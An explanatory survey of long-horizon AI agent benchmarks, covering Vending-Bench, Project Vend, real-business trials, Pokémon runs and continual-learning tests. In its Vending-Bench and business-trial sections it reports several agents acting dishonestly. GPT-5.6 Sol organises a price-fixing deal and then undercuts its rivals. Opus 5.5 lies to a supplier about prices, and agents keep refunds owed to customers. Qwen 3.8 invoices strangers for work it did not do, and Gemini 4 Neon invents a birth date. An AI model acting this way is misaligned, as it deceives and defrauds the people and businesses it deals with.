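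If the growth rate on benchmarks carries over to real tasks, a lower level only delays the same progress. A horizon one-sixteenth as long is four doublings behind, or a little over a year at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the growth rate doesn't carry over either. From records of how AI agents perform inside the companies that make them, he estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long.

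Part of that 33-fold gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes outsiders. Naam acknowledges that a specialist who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast, so an hour of an OpenAI researcher's work could be a ten-hour task on METR's scale. Even that adjustment would leave a roughly threefold gap.

The data behind the comparison come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published two days before METR's update. Agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March rate on the shorter tasks.

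We can use METR's formula to roughly estimate horizons from these rates if we assign each group of tasks a single middling length. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which agrees with Naam's account of slow progress at that level.

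A fit to two points is fragile, particularly for the 80% horizon, which is far shorter than the shortest tasks in the calculation. But the pattern makes sense if agents are learning to do more of the long tasks while still failing many short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as an ambiguous request or a faulty tool. That would also explain why researchers can give agents much longer tasks than they could in the spring but still have to check the short ones.

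## Vending-Bench: running a business over a long simulation

METR's tasks end when the agent hands in a result. Running a business is ongoing, and each day's orders and prices affect what the owner can do the next day. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, built Vending-Bench to test whether an agent can keep running a business over time. The agent operates a simulated vending machine, and its score is measured in money.

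Each decision in *Vending-Bench* is easy on its own. Backlund and Petersson (2025) chose a simple business to measure coherence over a long run separately from the ability to solve hard problems.

### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails them. GPT-4o writes their replies using real information about each company. Goods arrive a few days after an order. A second agent plays the human worker who stocks the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash.

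Vending-Bench simulates customers with a formula, whereas τ-bench uses language models. GPT-4o generated a reference price, normal sales level and price sensitivity for each product. The simulation then adjusts daily sales for the weekday, month, weather and product variety, and adds random noise.

Each action advances the clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. It ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The final score is net worth, which counts cash and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

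At each step, the model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of this history. It can keep older information in a scratchpad, a store of labelled values and a database that it can search by meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary to the scratchpad every day but never read any of them back.

### How the first runs broke down

Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, o3-mini $907 and GPT-4o $335, less than it started with. One person with no prior knowledge of the task reached $844 in five hours.

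Sonnet's average comes from five runs with widely varying results. Its net worth rose in only three of them, and in the worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. Much of the gain was unsold stock. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash, and it wasn't the run with the highest net worth.

Breakdowns usually began when the agent tried to restock the machine too early. It ordered the restocking on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived, and the second agent reported an error. The models could have solved the problem by checking again later, but they treated it as a crisis. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in prose instead of making them, and went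 about 1,300 messages without a working call.

A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash repeated over hundreds of messages that it had failed, then noticed the date on a delivery email and started selling again. The first error in these runs was ordinary and easy to fix, but most runs were ruined because the agents rarely fixed it.

### Whether memory was to blame

Backlund and Petersson checked whether runs broke down when the 30,000-token memory filled up. Sonnet's memory was full after 51 days on average, but its sales stopped after 102. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days, before its memory filled on day 111. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than a smaller one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length can't be the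 only cause of the breakdowns.

That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't rule out forgetting. With nine data points, a correlation of 0.167 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.75, so the relationship could still be strong. Old messages also start to drop out only when the memory is full, and the agent may not need one of them until weeks later. Forgetting probably doesn't explain Sonnet's shortest run, though, which lasted only about 18 days.

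### Vending-Bench 2

The second version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders.

The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year, and unsold stock no longer counts toward it. The agent's instructions include this rule.

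This table combines that leaderboard with the scores in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published on 24 September 2026.

| Model | Average final balance | Listed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Not listed |
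| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Not listed |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | ± $1,367 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | Not listed |

Models rank differently on Vending-Bench than on other tests. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest listed scores on OSWorld 2.0 but made half as much money here as Opus 4.7. Reasoning settings may explain some of the difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 notes that the model did best at high rather than maximum reasoning effort. Fees also vary by model, with a simulated year costing $104 for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for Astra.

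According to Andon Labs, the top models all stay equally active throughout the year and find good prices. Among agents that no longer break down, the score must depend mainly on prices. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks because it trusted its suppliers too much. Since an agent like that can be coherent and still earn little, Vending-Bench has partly shifted from testing coherence to testing bargaining.

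### A score without a maximum

A bank balance has no defined upper limit, so the test can still distinguish between models after percentage scores have clustered near 100, as they have on ARC-AGI-3. The record on Vending-Bench 2 nearly doubled between February and September, from about $8,000 to $15,515. One machine can serve only so many customers, which limits earnings in practice, but Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000 in a year, about four times Astra's result.

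A drawback of Vending-Bench is that it sets no balance that counts as success. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days, so Grok 4.3's average of $35 is clearly poor. But $15,515 is hard to interpret without knowing what a competent shopkeeper or a simple program would earn.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with a program that follows fixed stocking rules, in a larger simulation. One agent runs 20 machines for 180 days from a shared warehouse and pays for every restocking visit. Product popularity and sales volumes come from a real vending company's records. Four of the five models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, earned less than the program. The result shows that a profit can look impressive and still be less than simple rules would earn, though it doesn't carry over directly to Vending-Bench, where bargaining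 with suppliers matters more.

Dollars are also an uneven measure of performance. Going from $500 to $1,500 may require only keeping the machine full, while going from $14,500 to $15,500 may require a much better supplier. Balances depend on the simulator's assumptions too. If the simulated customers cared less about price, every agent could charge more, and balances would rise without any improvement in the models.

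### What five runs can support

The leaderboard averages five runs per model. That is enough to separate Astra from Grok 4.3, but not Opus 5 from Opus 4.7, whose averages differ by $245, far less than the uncertainty listed for either.

The $4,333 gap between Astra and Opus 5 is harder to judge, because its significance depends on what the listed uncertainties measure. If they are standard deviations of single runs, the gap is about four times its standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance. If they are standard errors of the averages, the gap is only about 1.8 times its standard error, which is not significant at the usual 95% level with five runs per model.

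Five runs are even less informative about rare disasters. A model that goes bankrupt in one run out of ten has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of avoiding bankruptcy in all five. Five runs without a bankruptcy are compatible with a true bankruptcy rate as high as 45%. An owner planning to leave an agent in charge for a year would want to know this rate at least as much as the average profit.

### Competing agents and dishonest profits

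In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score, which depends heavily on the competition. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 alone but averaged $10,530 in four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, three of which it won.

Prices also depend on whether the agents collude. Inc. Russia describes a July game in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle wholesale, below $2.15. Once its rivals had agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The agents could complain to a simulated management, which never intervened. A real price-fixing agreement could lead to prosecution, but in the simulation it affects only the agents' balances.

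The same problem arises when an agent works alone. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. The saving counts fully toward the score, as does money an agent keeps by ignoring a customer who is owed a refund.

High scores don't require such conduct. Andon Labs found no lies by GPT-6 Astra, which made about $6,000 more than Opus 5.5. But the balance alone doesn't show whether a profit was honest or whether a real business might have to pay it back.

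### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs gave an agent a similar job in the real world in 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. It lost money, partly because customers on Slack talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, largely eliminated loss-making weeks while the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius now had a customer database and a web browser, and could always see what it had paid for its stock. One of the most effective changes was requiring it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped much less. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers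 as it denied.

The improvement can't be credited to the models alone, because the tools and instructions also changed and Anthropic's staff were getting tired of pressing Claudius for deals. When reporters at the Wall Street Journal tried the system, it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in April 2026 provides the clearest sign that forgetting can hurt a real business. Futurism's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* reports that the Gemini agent running it had spent over $16,000 and taken in $5,700 by May. Some of the spending was on setup, but the agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that it forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its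 context window.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In the latest trial, agents had to invent the business as well as run it. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, lists 15 online businesses that all lost money. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The agents had bank accounts, web hosting and email, but they could not contact strangers to make sales and had to deliver within 24 hours.

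| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything, mainly because it spent little. An agent that did nothing would have beaten every business on the list. Fable's 11 sales brought in about $698, mostly from energy-code reports for builders and printed programmes for funerals, but it spent more than that on advertising. With so few businesses, the $113 gap between Astra and Fable is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so their order is uncertain.

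The losses would be larger if they included the cost of running the models. But 77 hours is very little time for a new company to recover its advertising costs, and many sound businesses would also have lost money by then. The trial is good evidence that these agents couldn't make a new business profitable quickly, but much weaker evidence about whether they could run an established shop.

In an earlier trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model spent a day running an existing phone app with 61 users. The app gained five users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs then gave seven models $300 and 72 hours each. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that none of them earned anything and almost all spent most of the time idle. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices,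 but if anyone had paid, a score based on revenue would have put Qwen first.

### Skills the simulation leaves out

The simulated machine stands in a street where customers pass by, so the agent never has to find any. In the December trial, finding customers was a large part of the job. All 12 sales came through Google Ads, and Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. The simulation also fixes the type of business in advance.

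Customers in the simulation can ask for refunds, but they can't talk the agent into lowering a price. Claudius lost much of its money by giving in to such requests. The simulation also doesn't test knowledge of the law. In the second phase of Project Vend, both agents were ready to agree a price for a future delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

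Vending-Bench also doesn't test managing human staff, because its worker is another program that is always available and needs no shifts or wages. By contrast, Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an Andon Labs agent has two human employees and a budget of $100,000.

The simulated agent starts with a working bank account, email address and location, whereas agents operating in the real world encounter forms that require identity details. In the December trial, Fable refused to enter a false birth date when signing up for a service, while Neon twice made one up. Faisal also reports that Astra declined to agree to websites' terms for its businesses and asked people for help 21 times.

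## Pokémon: playing one long game to the end

A Pokémon player has to reach the game's ending, whereas a Vending-Bench run stops after one simulated year, however the business is doing. Since February 2025, AI companies and hobbyists have livestreamed models' attempts to finish Pokémon games, starting with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Pokémon Red.

Pokémon Red is a children's role-playing game from 1996. The player explores towns and caves, trains creatures, beats eight gym leaders for a badge each and then wins a final series of battles. The rules are simple, but an agent may need tens of thousands of actions, far more than fit in a context window. Rewards can also come long after the actions that earn them. For example, a set of gold teeth in the Safari Zone looks worthless, but a player who gives it to a warden gains the ability to push boulders. The player needs that ability in Victory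 Road, a cave near the end of the game.

### Claude in Pokémon Red

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that, besides a screenshot, the harness gave Claude its location, the state of its team, the tiles it could walk on, a pathfinding tool and files for notes. A second copy of Claude reviewed the notes.

An older Claude model failed to leave the starting location. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges and took about 35,000 actions to reach the third gym. Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* reports that it spent nearly 80 hours in Mt. Moon, an early cave, before finding the right ladder.

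Commenters on Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025) traced one long delay to Claude's false belief that it could reach Cerulean City without crossing the Mt. Moon cave. Route 4 leads to the city, but the game uses that name for the road on both sides of the mountain. Whenever Claude wandered into the cave, it let its whole team faint so that the game would send it back outside, then went on looking for a path that didn't exist. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* presents the fainting as a novel solution, but adds that Claude then deleted its notes on the cave because it thought it had got through. According to one commenter, Claude escaped the loop only after the reviewing copy pointed it out.

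Bradshaw compares Claude with an average human time of 26 hours. That figure comes from players who finished the game and reported their times, so it leaves out everyone who gave up. Another commenter, Sam Marks, recalls being stuck in the first room at age eight or nine, because the way out is to stand on a mat and press down.

Later Claude models got further. Claude Opus 4.5 won all eight badges but was still stuck in Victory Road after 230,000 steps, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up*. It had ignored the gold teeth on its first visit to the Safari Zone but later realised its mistake and went back for them.

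By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had finished the game. The harness had also gained a tool for zooming in on the screen and a quicker way to run from random battles. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* acknowledges that Pokémon runs are too long and expensive for a rigorous benchmark, so it's hard to tell how much these changes helped.

### Why finishing times can't be ranked

Other companies' models had finished Pokémon games in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue, which is nearly the same game as Red, in an independent developer's project. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* notes that the model had significant technical support. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 completed Red, and TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* compares their step counts.

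| Model | Game | Result | What the harness supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Three badges; about 35,000 actions to reach the third gym | Screenshot, location, team, walkable tiles, pathfinding, notes, reviewing model |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Finished in about 406 hours | Screenshot, object positions, tile properties, pathfinding agent, code execution, map markers, notes |
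| o3 and GPT-5 | Red | Finished in 18,184 and 6,470 steps | Screenshot, location, team, money, tile colours, a minimap the model built, goal tracker, notes |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Finished; Anthropic gave no step count | Screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | FireRed | Finished; OpenAI's report gives no step count | "Vision-only" harness |

GPT-5 appears to have finished the game in less than a fifth of the actions Claude needed for part of it. But Karten and colleagues point out that the projects count "steps", "actions" and "turns" without a shared definition. Walking 30 tiles could be a single step for a model with a pathfinding tool, while a model that presses the buttons itself, at about three presses per turn, would need ten turns.

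Hours are also hard to compare. These streams paused the game while the model reasoned, so the total depends partly on how fast the provider's computers generate text. The aids also remove different parts of the problem. For instance, a model that receives a list of walkable tiles doesn't have to recognise walls.

Comparing models within one project is safer. The nearly threefold drop in steps from o3 to GPT-5 probably reflects a better model, unless the developer also improved the harness between runs.

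### Playing from screenshots

Anthropic announced in 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone. It didn't publish the harness, the cost or the number of attempts. The blogger qingze tested the first part of the claim with a harness of about 800 lines, described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5*. On each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes, then pressed buttons. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the history with a summary written by the model. The game kept running while the model reasoned.

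Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. This single run covered only one of eight badges, but it makes Anthropic's claim credible. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten FireRed with a vision-only harness. OpenAI cited its FireRed run when it attributed the model's low ARC-AGI-3 score to discarded reasoning.

The term "vision-only" can be misleading. qingze examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found only one that shows the model nothing but screenshots. Some that advertise human-like vision also read coordinates from the game's memory and paste them into the prompt.

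### A race with fixed rules

Karten and colleagues created the PokéAgent Challenge to allow fair comparisons. Its speedrunning track covers Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader, divided into 15 milestones. Agents see the screen and limited information about their team, and the game keeps running while they decide what to do. The track ranks agents by milestones reached, then by time. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best speedrunner took 18 minutes.

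The organisers ran five models in the same harness, which included pathfinding and helper agents for battles and puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. Because one model's times can vary threefold under fixed rules, a single livestreamed run is weak evidence of how models rank.

In the 2025 competition, 6 of 22 teams reached every milestone. The winner, Heatz, took 40 minutes. Its system used a language model to split the route into subgoals and write a script for each. It then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks through reinforcement learning. The fastest entry that used a language model throughout took 1 hour 29 minutes. Another entry, Deepest, took more than two hours but used only 649 actions, compared with 1,608 for Heatz.

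The challenge also has a two-player battle track, where specialised systems beat language models. Across 16 language models, battle ratings had an average rank correlation of only 0.45 with other benchmarks, although the highest correlation was 0.77.

Karten and colleagues found that models without a harness made effectively no progress in Emerald, and concluded that perception, memory and planning modules were necessary. Fable 5's first badge suggests that newer models need much less support, though its harness still supplied notes and summaries.

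*SpeedrunBench* (2026) compares newer models on Pokémon Blue by counting game frames, which avoids having to define a step. Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge in 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol in 283,474 and Grok 4.6 in 477,140. The human record is about 40,435. Kimi K3 didn't reach Route 2, which is near the start of the game.

### Recall, perception and learning

The internet is full of walkthroughs for Red, Blue and FireRed, so models have had many chances to memorise them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got lost for days. Knowing a written route doesn't help much if a model can't tell where it is on the screen or learn from a failed attempt.

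qingze's logs contain unusually clear evidence of recall. On turn 78 of the FireRed run, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it should collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in Viridian City. The game handed over this item 141 turns later. The prompt had told the model not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon, and the game was in Chinese, but its notes used the English names. In qingze's *Fable 5 plays Pokemon Sapphire vision only*, the model recited the order of the quests but called the game Ruby throughout, without ever checking the screen to see which version it was playing.

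In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze tested how much this recall helps by giving Fable 5 the same harness and another 2,000 turns in *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game whose Chinese version came out in January 2026. The game is probably almost absent from the model's training data.

| | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
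| Output tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

The model made about a third of the progress and wrote 80% more text. But qingze ran each game only once and acknowledges that the fan-made game has a harder opening map, so the lack of walkthroughs may not explain the whole difference. The model also had some relevant knowledge, because the fan-made game is built on FireRed. qingze plans to run a cleaner test that rearranges the map of FireRed itself, so that memorised routes lead the wrong way.

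The fan-made game also exposed a weakness in navigation. On turn 456, the model stood in front of a building that it said looked like a Pokémon Center, then walked past it. About 1,100 turns later, a quest sent it to the island's Pokémon Center. It recorded the quest correctly but returned to its starting base, and at the end of the run it was still guessing where the building was. qingze attributes the failure to the step of turning pixels into a map. Poor memory is an equally good explanation, since a note of the building's position would have solved the problem.

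The model also showed signs of learning within the run. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its team and won. It worked out that it could cross light blue water but not dark blue water.

Notes can preserve mistakes as well as lessons. *On getting unstuck* identifies false beliefs in Claude's notes as a common cause of its delays in Pokémon Red. In one of qingze's early tests, a small model wrote that all movement had failed, then relied on that note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns.

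Newer models keep better notes. qingze recounts a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 had accumulated 31 files after 14,000 steps and was stuck in the second town. At the same point, Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 organised files, including one for lessons from its failures. Opus 4.6 probably also had better vision, so its notes may not explain all of its lead.

Finishing the game is weak evidence of learning, because a model that keeps trying can eventually stumble on a solution. The follow-up on Opus 4.5 credits much of that model's progress to persistence. But luck alone wouldn't be enough. Commenters on Bradshaw's post argue that random button presses would take an absurdly long time to finish the game.

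### An obscure game: Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reduces the role of both recall and vision by using a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness, which consists almost entirely of cards and text. The agent gets the rules, a map and a card lookup tool. It plays the first five in-game days ten times. Each time it can complete up to 21 objectives, but it has to discover what they are. The agent can keep notes between playthroughs. Only the better of the last two playthroughs counts, so the first eight are practice.

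A player's main problem is fatigue, which removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that an expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and a random player loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1, so they got about 8 rounds a day, compared with the expert's 15.

Those models' scores stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs. The models tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, even though the choice of deck can double the maximum score. A strategy guide from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models had trouble acting on good advice as well as writing good notes, though Epoch AI later found that a more detailed guide helped more.

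GPT-6 Astra did far better in September. *Benjamin Ou*, an Epoch AI staff page summarising the researcher's reports, states that Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card that let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel. The best human tester had used the same card, and Epoch AI considered the tactic legitimate, but it banned the card because it wanted to test more than the discovery of a single trick.

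Epoch AI now reports that leading models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human. The human figures come from only 13 people, whom the benchmark's creators recruited through their own networks.

A high score could simply mean that a model plays well from the start. Epoch AI therefore compares runs of ten playthroughs with runs of two, in which the agent has no practice games. In July, practice made no measurable difference or lowered scores. By October, it helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete five more objectives in one setting and other leading models complete two to three more. This comparison is better evidence of learning than a finished Pokémon game, because it tests the same model with and without practice.

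The gains may understate what the models could learn. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because keeping useful notes without such help is part of the ability it wants to measure.

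## Tests of whether agents learn from one task to the next

Epoch AI's board-game test gives an agent practice games and then checks whether they helped. Few agent tests do this. Most clear the agent's memory after every task, so their scores can show how capable an agent is but not whether it improves with experience. Researchers call such improvement continual learning or lifelong learning.

### Measuring the gain from experience

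A test of continual learning gives the agent a stream of tasks that share something it can discover, such as the layout of a database. The agent gets feedback as it goes, which may be as simple as "right" or "wrong". The researchers then run the same agent on the same tasks but reset it before each one. The gain from learning is the difference in performance between the two runs.

In this invented example, two agents attempt the same five tasks many times, and the table gives their success rates.

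| Task | Agent A, memory kept | Agent A, reset | Agent B, memory kept | Agent B, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 65% | 40% |
| 4 | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 85% | 60% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

With memory, Agents A and B both average 60% and improve over the stream, so neither the average nor the rising curve distinguishes them. Agent A does equally well without memory, so it improved only because the later tasks were easier. Agent B averages 20 points lower without memory, which shows that it learned from earlier tasks.

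Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, divide the gain by the room the agent had for improvement:

normalised gain = (average with memory − average with resets) / (maximum − average with resets)

Agent B's normalised gain is (60 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 33%, and Agent A's is zero.

A reset control shows that something the agent kept was useful, but doesn't identify what it was. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends also comparing a memory method with an agent that has its full history in view and with one that has a fixed reference library. If the method beats the first, its advantage probably comes from how it selects or organises memories. If it also beats the second, accumulating experience helps.

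Some tests lack even a control in which the agent is reset between tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) consists of 120 chains of five work assignments, written by more than 50 professionals, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments when it could revise a failed submission once after feedback. According to the paper, measuring how much retained knowledge contributes would take a separate comparison with resets. The low score may mostly reflect hard assignments and strict marking, since a submission must meet every requirement on a checklist that averages 27 items.

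### StreamBench: learning from "right" and "wrong"

*StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) creates streams of tasks by shuffling seven existing datasets, which cover database queries, Python programming, tool use, medical diagnosis and question answering. After each answer, the only feedback the model receives is whether it was correct. The researchers tested three inexpensive models of the time: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku.

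The table gives the models' average accuracy on two of the datasets. In the last row, the three models took turns answering and shared one memory.

| What the model sees besides the question | Medical diagnosis | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.9% | 37.7% |
| Fixed examples chosen in advance | 61.0% | 33.3% |
| Similar past answers, labelled right or wrong | 54.0% | 35.5% |
| Similar past answers, correct ones only | 70.6% | 41.3% |
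| Correct answers from all three models | 83.5% | 43.1% |

Storing every answer made the models slightly worse at Python than having no memory, even though the wrong ones were labeled as wrong. Storing only correct answers helped on all seven datasets.

A model could achieve the large gain in diagnosis without working out a general rule. The dataset has 1,764 patients but only 49 possible diagnoses, so a model can often copy the diagnosis of a similar earlier patient. This is still a useful way to learn from experience.

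### Continual Learning Bench: hidden structure that changes

Asawa and colleagues designed six tasks around facts that a model can't know in advance. The tasks are monitoring radio channels, fixing bugs in two software projects, estimating survival from a fictional disease, querying a database, playing poker against opponents with fixed habits, and forecasting a furniture shop's sales.

In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that already knows which table and column to use might need one query and score 0.93, while one that has to rediscover them might need three and score 0.80.

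After question 20, the database changes. For instance, a new column holds the current electronics prices, but the old column stays in place. An agent that relies on what it learned earlier will keep reading outdated prices.

Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on this task, averaging 0.55 per question with memory and 0.21 with resets. That gain was 44% of the available improvement. The gains were smaller over all six tasks.

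| Model | What it keeps | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code session, with compaction | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Extracted memories, retrieved by relevance (Mem0) | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
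| GPT-5.4 | A playbook updated after each task (ACE) | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history outperforms dedicated memory systems. It did outperform notes and the playbook, but Mem0 matched it with the same model at almost the same cost. The streams are also short, at 12 to 120 problems each. Over months of work, a full history would no longer fit in the context window and would become harder to use.

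### Continual AutoResearch: faster, but seldom better

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer tasks. In each stream of tasks, an agent works through three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic from different networks of sensors. It has 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments, submit as many solutions as it likes and choose a final one. It can check its work on development data but doesn't see its scores on the hidden test. One copy of the agent keeps its conversation and files from problem to problem, and another starts each problem without them.

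The researchers measured the quality of the final solution and the average, over the 30 minutes, of the agent's best score so far. If an agent's only submission scores 80, that average is 40 if it submits at minute 15 and 64 if it submits at minute 6. The table shows how many points memory added to each measure.

| Model | Average over the 30 minutes | Final solution |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
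| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Memory gave every model an early lead, but the average lead shrank from 24 points a quarter of the way through to 1.2 points at the deadline. Much of the lead came from submitting a first working solution sooner, by about nine minutes for Kimi K3. After Qin and colleagues corrected for the timing and quality of the first solution, no model had an advantage from memory. Memory therefore seems to have saved set-up work more than it improved the research that followed.

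Most of these comparisons use a single pair of runs, so differences of a point or less mean little. The strongest models also had less room to improve, because they already did well after a reset.

### What an agent can carry forward

An agent can keep transcripts of earlier tasks, written lessons, programs or changes to the model's weights.

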